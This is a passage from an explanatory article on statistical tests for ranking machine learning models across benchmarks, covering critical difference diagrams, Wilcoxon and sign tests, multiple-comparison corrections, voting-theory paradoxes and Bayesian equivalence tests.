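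With more models, the approximation can instead require too large a difference. For 25 models on five datasets, Eisinga and colleagues found an exact critical difference of 83 between two rank sums, or 16.6 places in average rank. The normal approximation gave 88, or 17.6 places. Both figures include a Bonferroni correction for all 300 pairs of models.

They also conclude that the distribution used in the Nemenyi test makes the critical difference too low, especially when there are more datasets than models. This criticism may be too harsh, because their exact values for all pairs include the Bonferroni correction, which is conservative, whereas the Nemenyi test accounts for the correlations between pairs. For ten models, the cut-off is 3.26 using the normal distribution with a Bonferroni correction and 3.164 using the Nemenyi test, and this difference would remain however many datasets there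 were.

Ties can produce half ranks, which require a further adjustment. The rank sums of the best and worst versions of C4.5 differ by 16.5, so Eisinga and colleagues would average the exact p-values for differences of 16 and 17. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.016, or 0.094 after correction for six pairwise comparisons. This agrees with the Nemenyi result that the two versions differ at the 0.10 level but not at 0.05.

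Even with exact p-values, all these tests calculate the scatter as if every model in the pool were equally good. Eisinga and colleagues note that when the models differ, this usually overstates the variance and makes the tests less likely to detect real differences.

Suppose that two models always take the first two places among ten. Their ranks differ by one on every dataset, so the gap between their average ranks is at most 1. With ten models, the critical difference is above 1 unless there are at least 184 datasets. With fewer, the Nemenyi test can't separate the two models even if one wins every time, although six straight wins would be enough in a test on these two alone. Benavoli and colleagues similarly objected in 2016 that adding or removing one model can change the test's result for two others.

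Some tests estimate the variance from the observed ranks instead. The best known is the Conover test, which often detects differences better. But it doesn't correct for the number of pairs, and its threshold falls as the overall Friedman result becomes stronger. Eisinga and colleagues therefore warn that its nominal 0.05 level has no real meaning as a probability of error.

### What a gap below the critical difference means

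A gap smaller than the critical difference means that the data are compatible with no difference, but usually with many other values too. Adding the critical difference to the observed gap and subtracting it gives a rough range for the true gap. For MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime, this is 0.49 ± 0.59, or from −0.10 to 1.08, so MultiROCKET could be very slightly worse than H-InceptionTime or more than a full place better. The test gives no reason to prefer zero to the other values in this range, and the most plausible value is still the observed gap of 0.49.

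Sharing a bar in a critical difference diagram therefore does not mean that models are equal. In the C4.5 diagram at the 0.10 level, the version with $cf$ tuned shares one bar with the untuned version and another with the two best versions. If sharing a bar meant equality, the untuned version would also equal the two best, but it differs from them. Demšar calls it "statistical nonsense" to say that the version with $cf$ tuned belongs to both groups, and says that the experiment does not have enough data to tell which group it belongs to.

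When a test covers few datasets, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that methods perform equally well. Demšar reanalyses a comparison of six ways to score keywords on five sets of web pages, and describes the three best as seeming to perform equivalently. With six methods and five datasets, the critical difference at the 0.05 level is about 3.4 places out of a possible 5, so the test could hardly have separated those three. Similarly, *PoolBench* treats the lack of significant differences among its best strategies as "confirming that top-tier strategies are pairwise comparable", but with 11 concepts it is weak evidence of that.

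A large gap also needs care, because the 5% limit on false positives applies to a single diagram and many papers draw one for each measure. The narrativity study found significant Friedman results on 11 measures and then compared every pair of methods on each. The study of household appliances did not correct for running several analyses, so it presents its p-values as descriptive only.

A significant gap in ranks can also come with a small gap in error. *ScoringBench* tries to account for this by reporting an effect size, Akinshin's γ, that compares each model with the leader. TabPFNv2.6 is 14 places behind the leader in average rank, well beyond the critical difference, but its median error is only 4% higher and the benchmark labels the effect "negligible". However, the XGBoost baseline gets the same label even though its median error is 26% higher. This seems to be because γ divides the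 gap between the two medians by the spread of errors across datasets. That spread is so large on this benchmark that even a 26% difference gives a small γ.

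## The case for comparing models only in pairs

The gap between the average ranks of models A and B also depends on the other models in the pool, and so does any test of that gap. Some critics of average ranks therefore argue that a comparison of A and B should use only the results for those two models. They usually propose a separate test for each pair of models. The gap between average errors also depends only on the two models' results, but the errors must be on a common scale.

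### How other models change the order

In the earlier ten-dataset example, adding four models that each have an error of 0.30 puts B ahead of A on average rank. Each added model finishes behind B and ahead of A on datasets 9 and 10, so each one adds 0.2 to A's average rank and leaves B's unchanged.

| Models added | Average rank of A | Average rank of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
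| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Three such models are enough to produce a tie, although A still beats B on eight of the ten datasets.

With more datasets, adding models can even reverse a significant result. Suppose there were 200 datasets in the same proportions, so that A won 160 and B won 40. With only these two models, A leads by 0.6 places in average rank, and the critical difference is 0.14. With eight more models whose errors are all close to 0.30, B leads by 1.0 places, and the critical difference is 0.96. Under the Nemenyi test, A would be significantly better in the small pool and B would be significantly better in the large one, although neither model's results changed.

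Such models are easy to find, because weaker versions of B would probably do well on the same datasets as B. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes a paper that compares a new model and several weaker variants of it with one existing rival. The variants also beat the rival on the datasets where the new model does, and finish behind both on the rest. With $n$ variants, the new model ranks $n+1$ places above the rival on each dataset it wins and one place below on each it loses, so it has the better average rank if it wins more than $1/(n+2)$ of the datasets. With four variants, that is more than one dataset in six.

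Authors often include variants for good reasons, such as showing which parts of a new method matter, so this can happen without any intent to mislead. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found a similar effect in published results for time-series classifiers. InceptionTime, a neural network, has a better average rank than DrCIF when the pool includes ResNet, a weaker neural network. If STSF, a weaker relative of DrCIF, replaces ResNet, DrCIF has the better average rank.

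### Three examples against the mean-rank test

Benavoli and colleagues direct their criticism at what they call the mean-ranks test, which divides the gap between two average ranks by the same standard deviation as the Nemenyi test. They use a Bonferroni correction to set the cut-off. Their first example has five invented algorithms and 20 datasets:

| Algorithm | Accuracy on datasets 1–10 | Accuracy on datasets 11–20 | Ranks | Average rank |
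|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 5 and 3 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 3 and 2 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |

A and B are evenly matched. Each beats the other by 30 points on ten datasets, so any reasonable test on the two of them alone gives a p-value of 1. But when all five algorithms are ranked together, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.40, so B counts as significantly better. This happens because the other three algorithms all finish between A and B on the datasets that B wins, but never on the datasets that A wins. B therefore finishes four places ahead of A on each dataset it wins and only one place behind on each dataset it loses.

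The second example shows the opposite error, where the mean-rank test misses a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated five algorithms on 20 datasets, drawing each algorithm's performance from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The means were 0 for A, 1.5 for B, and 5, 6 and 7 for the others. They measured each test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. For A against B, without correction for multiple comparisons, the power was 0.94 for a sign test, which counts wins, and 0.046 for the mean-rank test.

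This happens because the other three algorithms nearly always beat both A and B, so the ranks of A and B almost always differ by one place. With five algorithms in the pool, however, the test calculates the scatter as if any of them could finish anywhere, and requires a gap of 0.98 in average rank. B could reach that only by beating A on all 20 datasets, while the sign test needs only 15 wins. B has about an 86% chance of winning on any one dataset, so it wins on all 20 less than 5% of the time.

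Benavoli and colleagues compared seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. In a pool with a decision tree and a classifier called AODE, the average ranks of hidden naive Bayes and ordinary naive Bayes differ by 0.76. This exceeds the critical difference of 0.66, so hidden naive Bayes is significantly better. Replacing AODE with a second version of the decision tree shrinks the gap to 0.61, which is no longer significant.

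They repeated the test with other pools that included both classifiers. The difference was significant in seven of the ten pools of four, nine of the ten pools of five, and three of the five pools of six. For four of the 21 possible pairs of classifiers, whether the difference was significant depended on the pool.

These real results are less alarming than the invented ones. Hidden naive Bayes has the better average rank in both of the pools that Benavoli and colleagues describe in detail. The gap is close to the critical difference each time, so a small change can determine whether it is significant. A Wilcoxon test on the two classifiers alone gives a clearer result, with a p-value of 0.0002, which would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs.

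Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the mean-rank test with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, corrected for the number of comparisons. They consider Bayesian versions of these tests better still. Frontiers Journals' *Pairwise statistical comparisons of multiple algorithms* (2026) describes a paper by a team under Min-Ling Zhang that also recommends the Wilcoxon test. The team's objection, covered in the last section, is that a critical difference greater than one place can hide a consistent winner.

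### The sign test

The sign test is the coin-toss calculation from the first section, where A's eight wins out of ten gave a p-value of 0.11. It uses only the direction of each difference, so the errors can be on any scale, but it assumes the datasets are independent. For larger samples, Demšar gives a rule of thumb that a model needs about $N/2 + \sqrt{N}$ wins out of $N$ for a significant result, which is 60 wins with 100 datasets. Ties count as half a win for each model.

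Some researchers count only the datasets on which a separate test finds a significant difference, because the other wins may be luck. Demšar objects with an example in which A beats B on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of those wins but hardly all of them, and leaving out the non-significant wins would discard all of this evidence.

The sign test ignores the size of the differences and often has little power. A version of the decision-tree program C4.5 with the setting $m$ tuned beats another version on 11 of 14 datasets, counting two ties as one win. This is significant at the 0.05 level according to Demšar's table of critical values, but the exact p-value is 0.057, so the table seems to rely on a normal approximation.

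### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes some account of the size of the differences. It ranks the datasets by how far apart the two models are, without comparing either model with any others. The steps are:

1. Subtract one model's error from the other's on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1. Tied differences share the mean of their ranks.
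3. Add up the ranks of the datasets that each model won. Datasets on which the models tie count half for each.
4. Take the smaller sum, $T$, and compare it with a table of critical values. A small $T$ means that one model won nearly all the datasets with large differences.

In the ten-dataset example, A wins eight datasets by 0.01. These are the eight smallest differences, so each gets the mean of ranks 1 to 8, which is 4.5. B wins two datasets by 0.20, and each gets 9.5. The sums are

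$$8 \times 4.5 = 36 \text{ for A}, \qquad 2 \times 9.5 = 19 \text{ for B}$$

so $T = 19$. With ten datasets, $T$ must be 8 or less for significance at the 0.05 level, so this result is nowhere near significant. For larger samples, $T$ is approximately normal if the models are equally good, and one can use

$$z = \frac{T - \frac{1}{4}N(N+1)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{24}N(N+1)(2N+1)}}$$

Here $z \approx -0.87$, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.39.

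The evidence for A is weaker than in the sign test because B's two wins are the largest differences. If B had won three datasets by 0.20 and A had won seven by 0.01, the rank sums would have been 28 for A and 27 for B, almost a draw. But the test uses only the order of the differences, so B's two wins would count just as much if they had been by 0.02 or by 20.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is often more powerful than the sign test. For two versions of C4.5 compared on 14 datasets, Demšar finds rank sums of 93 and 12. The test statistic $T$ is the smaller sum, 12, and the difference is significant because $T$ is no more than 21. The difference between these two versions was not significant in the Nemenyi test on all four versions.

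The Wilcoxon test makes stronger assumptions in return. It assumes that a larger difference on one dataset matters more than a smaller one on another, so the units still affect the result somewhat. If dataset 1 is measured in grams instead of kilograms, A's advantage there becomes the largest of the ten differences, and $T$ falls from 19 to 17. The same change affects the average error much more, reversing the order of the models. When a benchmark mixes types of error, taking the logarithm of each error first would be safer, because the units then cancel in the differences.

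The test also assumes that if the two models are equally good, the differences are spread symmetrically around zero. Benavoli and colleagues recommend the sign test when this assumption is doubtful. It is doubtful in the ten-dataset example, where one model has many tiny wins and the other has a few large ones.

In *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*, Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker compared several methods in simulations with five or ten algorithms and 20 or 40 test cases. They compared pairs of algorithms only when a version of the Friedman test was significant. When the algorithms were equally good, both the Nemenyi test and corrected Wilcoxon tests gave at least one false positive in about 3–5% of simulations. When the algorithms differed, the Wilcoxon tests detected more of the pairwise differences. With 20 cases, the Nemenyi test never separated all five algorithms,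 however far apart they were. Foucart and colleagues point out that their simulated differences were symmetrical, as the Wilcoxon test assumes, but that real ones may not be.

### Holm's correction

Holm's correction limits the family-wise error rate, as the Bonferroni correction does, but is less strict. With $m$ tests, one sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, up to 0.05 for the last. One stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that result and all the rest as not significant.

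The relaxed thresholds still keep the probability of any false positive at or below 0.05. Suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ null hypotheses are true. At most $m - m_0$ false ones can come before the first true one, so the first true one is tested at a threshold of at most $0.05/m_0$. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ true hypotheses to have a p-value at or below $0.05/m_0$, which happens with probability at most $m_0 \times 0.05/m_0 = 0.05$.

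Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues give Wilcoxon p-values for the ten pairs of time-series classifiers from the earlier sections:

| Pair | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET and ResNet | ≤ 0.0001 | 0.0050 | yes |
| H-InceptionTime and ResNet | ≤ 0.0001 | 0.0056 | yes |
| ROCKET and ResNet | 0.0001 | 0.0063 | yes |
| InceptionTime and ResNet | 0.0001 | 0.0071 | yes |
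| MultiROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | yes |
| MultiROCKET and ROCKET | 0.0023 | 0.0100 | yes |
| MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | 0.0125 | no |
| H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.0489 | 0.0167 | no |
| ROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.1549 | 0.0250 | no |
| ROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.7452 | 0.0500 | no |

MultiROCKET, which has the best average rank, narrowly misses a significant lead over H-InceptionTime.

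Foucart and colleagues suggest turning such results into a range of possible places for each model. The best place is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better, and the worst is $k$ minus the number that are significantly worse. MultiROCKET's range is first to second, ROCKET's and InceptionTime's are both second to fourth, and ResNet is fifth. H-InceptionTime's range is first to fourth, so it could still be the best of the five.

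Stronger corrections use the logical links between the tests. In the table, MultiROCKET differs significantly from ROCKET and InceptionTime. If MultiROCKET were equal to H-InceptionTime, H-InceptionTime would also have to differ from those two. At most three of the four remaining null hypotheses can therefore be true, so the next threshold can be 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.0167 instead of 0.0125. MultiROCKET's lead over H-InceptionTime (p = 0.0149) is then significant.

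This is Shaffer's dynamic procedure. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes it along with a simpler version that uses fixed thresholds. The paper also describes the Bergmann–Hommel procedure, which checks every combination of null hypotheses that could be true together. MultiROCKET's lead is also significant under this procedure. In the paper's comparison of five classifiers on 30 datasets, a Bonferroni correction found four of the ten pairs significantly different, Holm's found five, Shaffer's fixed thresholds six and Bergmann–Hommel eight. Bergmann–Hommel needs far more computation as the pool grows, because the number of combinations rises from 51 for five models to 21,146 for nine.

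García and Herrera apply these corrections to p-values from average ranks, so the other models in the pool still affect the p-values. Applying the same corrections to p-values from Wilcoxon tests avoids this.

### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

Even with Wilcoxon tests, Holm's correction makes the result for a pair depend on which other models are compared. If all the smaller p-values are below their own thresholds, the threshold for a pair is 0.05 divided by the number of pairs whose p-values are at least as large, counting the pair itself. For MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime there are four such pairs, so the threshold is 0.0125. Without ROCKET in the comparison there are only two, so the threshold rises to 0.025 and MultiROCKET's lead becomes significant. The difference between H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime also becomes significant, because its p-value of 0.0489 is now the largest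 and only has to be below 0.05.

Removing ResNet instead doesn't affect the comparison between MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime, because all of ResNet's p-values are smaller than the p-value for that pair. So a model that clearly differs from all the others has little effect on the correction, but adding several models that perform alike makes it harder for other pairs to reach significance.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues tested how often the other classifiers in a comparison affect which differences are significant, using results for 23 classifiers on 108 datasets. They formed 3,876 pools by combining four strong classifiers (DrCIF, HC2, Hydra and MultiROCKET) with every possible set of four from the remaining 19. They applied Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction to each pool. The six pairs among the original four showed four different patterns of significant results, depending on which classifiers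 were added. The most common pattern appeared in 1,876 pools (48%) and the least common in 123.

Their alternative is the Multiple Comparison Matrix, a grid with one cell for each pair of models. Each cell contains the mean difference between the two models, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. The cell for MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime shows a mean accuracy difference of 0.0127, 60 wins, 12 ties, 36 losses and a p-value of 0.0149. The matrix lists the models in order of mean accuracy, so adding another model changes neither the existing cells nor the relative order of the existing models. Authors who propose a new model can choose to show only the comparisons between it and existing models.

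The matrix contains more information than a critical difference diagram, but it grows quickly with the number of models. Five models form ten pairs, while the 51 models in *ScoringBench* would form 1,275. Ordering the models by a mean also assumes that scores are comparable across datasets. This assumption is more plausible here, where every score is an accuracy, than on a benchmark that mixes log-loss with RMSE.

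### Is it safe to leave out the correction?

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out the correction. Two studies with identical results for A and B can reach different conclusions just because one included more models. A stricter threshold also makes it easier to miss real differences, and they see no clear reason to treat false positives as the worse error. Researchers could exploit the correction by adding models until their own was "not significantly worse" than the best. A full correction would also have to count every variant that researchers tried and discarded during development, which nobody can do in practice.

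The main argument for a correction, given in the first section, is that there are more false positives without it. With 23 equally good models there are 253 pairs, so one would expect about 13 false positives at the 0.05 level. Demšar objects to lists of significant pairs because readers cannot tell which are due to chance.

Researchers have much less room for manipulation if they choose the pool and the comparisons before they see any results, because they then cannot add or drop models to move a threshold. Thresholds can still differ between studies, but each study's error rate keeps its intended meaning.

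The choice of comparisons can matter as much as the choice of correction, as MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime show. The p-value is 0.0149 in every row:

| Planned comparisons | Correction | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This pair only | none | 0.0500 | yes |
| All ten pairs | Bonferroni | 0.0050 | no |
| All ten pairs | Holm | 0.0125 | no |
| All ten pairs | Shaffer's dynamic procedure | 0.0167 | yes |
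| The six pairs without ROCKET | Holm | 0.0250 | yes |
| MultiROCKET against each of the others | Holm | 0.0500 | yes |

Someone who saw the results first could pick whichever row suited them. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the pool affects only the threshold. If authors report the uncorrected p-values and say how many comparisons they planned, readers can see the evidence for each pair and still apply a correction. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues go further and treat the p-value only as a description of how strongly two sets of results differ. They doubt that it supports conclusions about new datasets, since researchers often develop their models on the same benchmark.

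### What voting theory adds

If the datasets are voters and the models are candidates, the demand that only A and B should matter is a condition that voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it conflicts with other reasonable conditions. For a benchmark with at least three models and two datasets, no rule for combining the rankings can do all of the following:

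- turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall order
- place one model above another whenever it is better on every dataset
- order any two models using only how each dataset orders those two
- avoid letting one dataset decide every comparison alone

The average rank fails the third condition. Pairwise majority, which puts A above B if A wins on more datasets, meets the third but fails the first. Suppose one dataset ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two datasets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. These results form a cycle, so no overall order agrees with all three.

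The average error avoids the problem because Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that work from rankings. It gives a consistent order that does not depend on the pool. It does this by using the sizes of the errors, which again raises the question of whether they are comparable across datasets.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in HELM's results on MMLU, with measures rather than datasets as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

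They then ranked models by average rank over the same three measures and added one more model to see whether the order of the others changed. It did in 44 subjects. In high-school world history, for example, they added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 models already in the pool. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, because the new model was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5.

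These counts show that both problems are easy to find, but they probably overstate how much the problems affect a typical leaderboard. The researchers searched for cycles and counted a subject if they found even one. Accuracy, speed and length also conflict more than scores on different datasets do, because accurate models are often slow, whereas a model that is good at one dataset is usually good at others.

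Cycles cannot occur if the rankings have enough structure. For example, pairwise majority always gives a consistent order if the rankings are single-peaked. This means that all the models can be placed along one line, such as from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures from HELM, and in 1,426 of them (41%) the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects.

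### Which rules are hardest to rig

Adding weak variants is only one way to manipulate a leaderboard. The study of benchmark rigging by Gordienko and colleagues, which an earlier section described, also covers median scores and pairwise majority. The table shows the median number of tasks that a developer would have to train on to put a model first under each rule:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | Can other models change the order of two models? |
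|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 | no |
| Median score | 23 | 12 | no |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | no |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | yes |

Under pairwise majority, a model takes first place if it wins or ties at least half the tasks against every rival. A developer can always achieve this by training on half the tasks, so no model needs training on more than 29 subjects on one benchmark or 12 tasks on the other. The typical model needs the maximum on both. Under the win rate, a model may need training on more than half the tasks, because it also has to make up for its low ranks on the tasks it was not trained on.

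The medians mostly describe weaker models, which would have to improve a lot to reach first place. Models already near the top are a more realistic concern. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough to put 14% of the models first by mean score, but only 5% by either pairwise majority or win rate. There are just 22 models, so these percentages represent three models and one model.

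Cycles did not affect first place under pairwise majority in this study, because on both benchmarks one model beat every other model on a majority of tasks. This suggests that cycles are a smaller problem when models are compared across tasks that use the same measure than when they are compared across conflicting measures such as accuracy and speed.

The win rate is therefore the hardest of the four to rig by training on the test data, but the only one that can be changed by adding other models. HELM's developers said they switched to mean scores partly because the win rate depends on the pool of models and is sensitive to small changes in score. A benchmark that keeps the win rate can reduce the problem by fixing the pool and limiting how many variants of one model it contains.

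## The case for reporting probabilities and intervals

All the tests so far give a p-value or a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". Someone choosing between two models would rather know how likely one is to be better, and by how much. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) argue that machine learning researchers should give up significance tests and report those probabilities instead. Demšar, who recommended such tests in 2006, co-wrote the paper.

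One complaint about p-values is that they mix the size of a difference with the amount of data. No two models have exactly the same accuracy, so with enough datasets almost any difference becomes significant. If A's error is 0.0001 lower than B's on each of ten datasets, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.002, the same as if the gap were 0.1. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) simulated two classifiers with a trivial difference in accuracy. With 50 datasets, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in about 25% of the simulations, and this share grew with the number of datasets. The classifiers did differ, but choosing the better one would have improved accuracy very little.

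A large p-value does not show that two models are equal, so researchers need a different calculation to tell practical equality from a lack of data.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

Benavoli and colleagues propose a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test. Bayesian methods start from a prior, which describes what seems plausible before seeing the data. They then use the data to update the prior into a posterior, which assigns probabilities to the possible answers.

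The test also needs a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences that are too small to matter. For classifiers, Benavoli and colleagues suggest one percentage point of accuracy in either direction. With $r$ for the edge of this region, the steps are:

1. On each dataset $i$, subtract A's error from B's to get a difference $z_i$, which is positive when A is better.
2. Add an imaginary dataset with a difference of zero, which counts half as much as a real one. This is the prior.
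3. Give every dataset a random weight $w_i$, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Take every pair of datasets, including each dataset paired with itself, and average the two differences. Add up the weights of the pairs in which A is better by more than $r$, those in which the average is within the region, and those in which B is better by more than $r$.
5. Note which of these three shares is largest.
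6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times with new weights. Benavoli and colleagues use 150,000 repetitions, which take less than a second.

A's share in step 4 is

$$\theta_A = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j \,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{z_i + z_j}{2} > r\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The probability that A is practically better is the fraction of repetitions in which $\theta_A$ is the largest share. The random weights do much the same job as a bootstrap over datasets, since they vary how much each dataset counts.

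Averaging pairs of datasets connects the method to the Wilcoxon test. In the ten-dataset example, A is better on average in 36 of the 55 different pairs and B in the other 19. These counts equal the test's two rank sums.

With no region of equivalence, the Bayesian test gives about an 81% chance that A is better. That is close to the 0.80 obtained by subtracting half the Wilcoxon p-value of 0.39 from one, so the two tests use nearly the same information from the data. Adding a region of equivalence changes the result much more. With $r = 0.01$, the Bayesian test gives about an 82% chance that A and B are practically equivalent and an 18% chance that B is better.

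Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers on 54 datasets. Four of their ten pairs show how differently the two tests can come out:

| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | First is better | Equivalent | Second is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | 0.000001 | 0% | 10.3% | 89.7% |
| Decision tree and grafted decision tree | below 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.1% | 95.6% | 4.2% |
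| Naive Bayes and decision tree | 0.463 | 22.8% | 0.4% | 76.8% |

The p-values alone don't show which pairs are practically equivalent. The difference between the two decision trees is statistically significant, but they are practically the same. The last two pairs both have large p-values, but AODE and hidden naive Bayes are very probably equivalent, while naive Bayes and the decision tree almost certainly are not.

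Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues ran the test on results from 108 datasets for two time-series classifiers from earlier sections, ROCKET and InceptionTime. It gave a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is practically better, 17.3% that the two are equivalent, and 5.0% that InceptionTime is practically better. The Wilcoxon p-value for the same pair is 0.15, so a significance test would not find a difference. Someone choosing between them still has a fairly good reason to pick ROCKET.

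The 77.7% is the proportion of repetitions in which ROCKET's share was the largest of the three, so it would still be high if that share were well under half in most repetitions. It doesn't measure how many datasets ROCKET won or how large its advantage was. ROCKET won only 58 of the 108 datasets and tied on seven, and its mean accuracy was only 0.0041 higher.

For most comparisons, Benavoli and colleagues prefer a hierarchical model, which uses every cross-validation result instead of one average per dataset. It estimates the true difference on each dataset and the average difference across the population of datasets, giving less weight to datasets with noisy results. It agreed with the signed-rank version on most pairs, but not on AODE against the decision tree. The signed-rank version gave AODE a 91% chance of being better, while the hierarchical model gave it 46%, and a 51% chance that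 the two were equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues attribute such gaps to large variation in the cross-validation results. According to the 2016 simulation study, the hierarchical model is more conservative than the Wilcoxon test, so it may miss some real differences.

### Choosing the region and the prior

One objection is that the answer depends on a region somebody has to choose. In the ten-dataset example, A wins eight datasets by exactly 0.01. With $r = 0.01$, those wins count as ties and A has practically no chance of being better, but with $r = 0.009$, its chance is about 76%.

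The verdict of equivalence is also misleading here, because choosing A adds 0.20 to the error on one dataset in five. The region applies to the typical difference, which a few very large differences barely change.

How much one percentage point matters depends on the starting accuracy. Raising accuracy from 99.0% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of the errors, yet the gain falls inside the region. Other papers use quite different regions. *Robustness and Invariance of Hybrid Metaheuristics under Objective Function Transformations* (2025), which compares optimisation algorithms on 29 test functions, uses 10 units of the function's value. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark for language models in software engineering, uses a tenth of Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two models relative to the spread of their scores. Its region therefore depends on the results.

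*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) points out that Benavoli and colleagues propose a region only for accuracy, and that no single region makes sense when a benchmark mixes different error measures. Taking logarithms of the errors would help with this problem of units, because the region would then be a percentage of the error, but someone would still have to decide which percentage matters.

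One reply is that a significance test also has a region, with a width of zero, which is rarely what anyone wants. Most of the benefit seems to come from the region rather than the Bayesian calculation. Benavoli and colleagues show this, perhaps unintentionally, when they compare the five classifiers on each dataset separately. They choose a prior that makes the posterior numerically identical to the distribution behind the ordinary test, then add the one-point region. Of 341 comparisons that were not significant, 74 were practically equivalent with more than 95% probability. Of 199 significant ones, 142 were practically different, six were equivalent and 51 were undecided.

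The prior matters less, at least with many datasets. When Benavoli and colleagues changed the imaginary dataset from a tie to an extreme win for one classifier, and then for the other, AODE's chance of being better than naive Bayes stayed between 88.8% and 90.4%. The effect is larger with ten datasets. In the example with no region, the same change moves A's chance of being better between roughly 70% and 85%.

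The Bayesian test returns a probability however few datasets there are, but it does not add to the information they contain. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) uses 14 datasets to compare 33 methods for predicting which borrowers will default, and seven to compare 27 methods for predicting how much lenders will lose. It adds the Bayesian test partly because classical tests lose power with so few datasets. The paper also picks the best methods on the same benchmark that it uses to compare them, so it calls its analysis exploratory.

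Researchers also disagree about multiple comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues do not correct for them, and rely on the region of practical equivalence to limit false alarms. The 2022 paper on the Bradley–Terry model objects that they designed the test for two algorithms, and that using it to rank many is problematic.

### The chance of winning a new dataset

The probability that A is better than B overall differs from the probability that A will win on the next dataset. Painsky estimates the probability of winning on the next dataset for every model in a pool, and argues that estimating it from the share of past wins wastes information, since a model that often comes second is probably more likely to win in future than one that usually comes last.

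The proposed estimate gives some credit for lower places. If $n_{jm}$ is the number of datasets on which model $j$ came in place $m$, its estimated chance of winning is

$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m} v_m\, n_{jm}$$

where the weights $v_m$ add up to 1 and never increase from one place to the next. Putting all the weight on first place gives the share of wins. Weights that fall by equal steps to zero for last place give the Borda count, and therefore the same order as the average rank. The estimate is in this sense a compromise between counting wins and averaging ranks.

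Painsky chooses the weights by leaving out one dataset at a time. For each candidate set of weights, Painsky estimates the models' chances of winning from the remaining datasets and checks how much probability the estimates gave to the model that won on the omitted one. The best weights give the winners the most probability over all the datasets. Painsky normally uses only the first three places, because the weights for lower places turn out to be negligible.

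On one real benchmark, Painsky's method chose weights of 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19. Applied to Painsky's example from the first section, with three algorithms and five datasets, those weights give:

| | First places | Second places | Third places | Share of wins | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 36% |
| Algorithm Y | 2 | 0 | 3 | 40% | 31% |
| Algorithm Z | 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 33% |

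X goes from last to first. With weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it would stay last with 28%. The answer therefore depends on how well second places predict wins on the benchmark, and five datasets are far too few to estimate that.

Painsky tested the method on three published comparisons of tabular models. For each, Painsky estimated every model's chance of winning from some of the datasets and scored the estimates on the rest. The score is the average of $-\ln \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated chance for the model that won, so lower is better.

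| Benchmark | Share of wins | Borda count | Bradley–Terry | Painsky's estimate | p-value against share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabZilla, 36 difficult datasets | 1.86 | 1.91 | 1.97 | 1.78 | 0.0075 |
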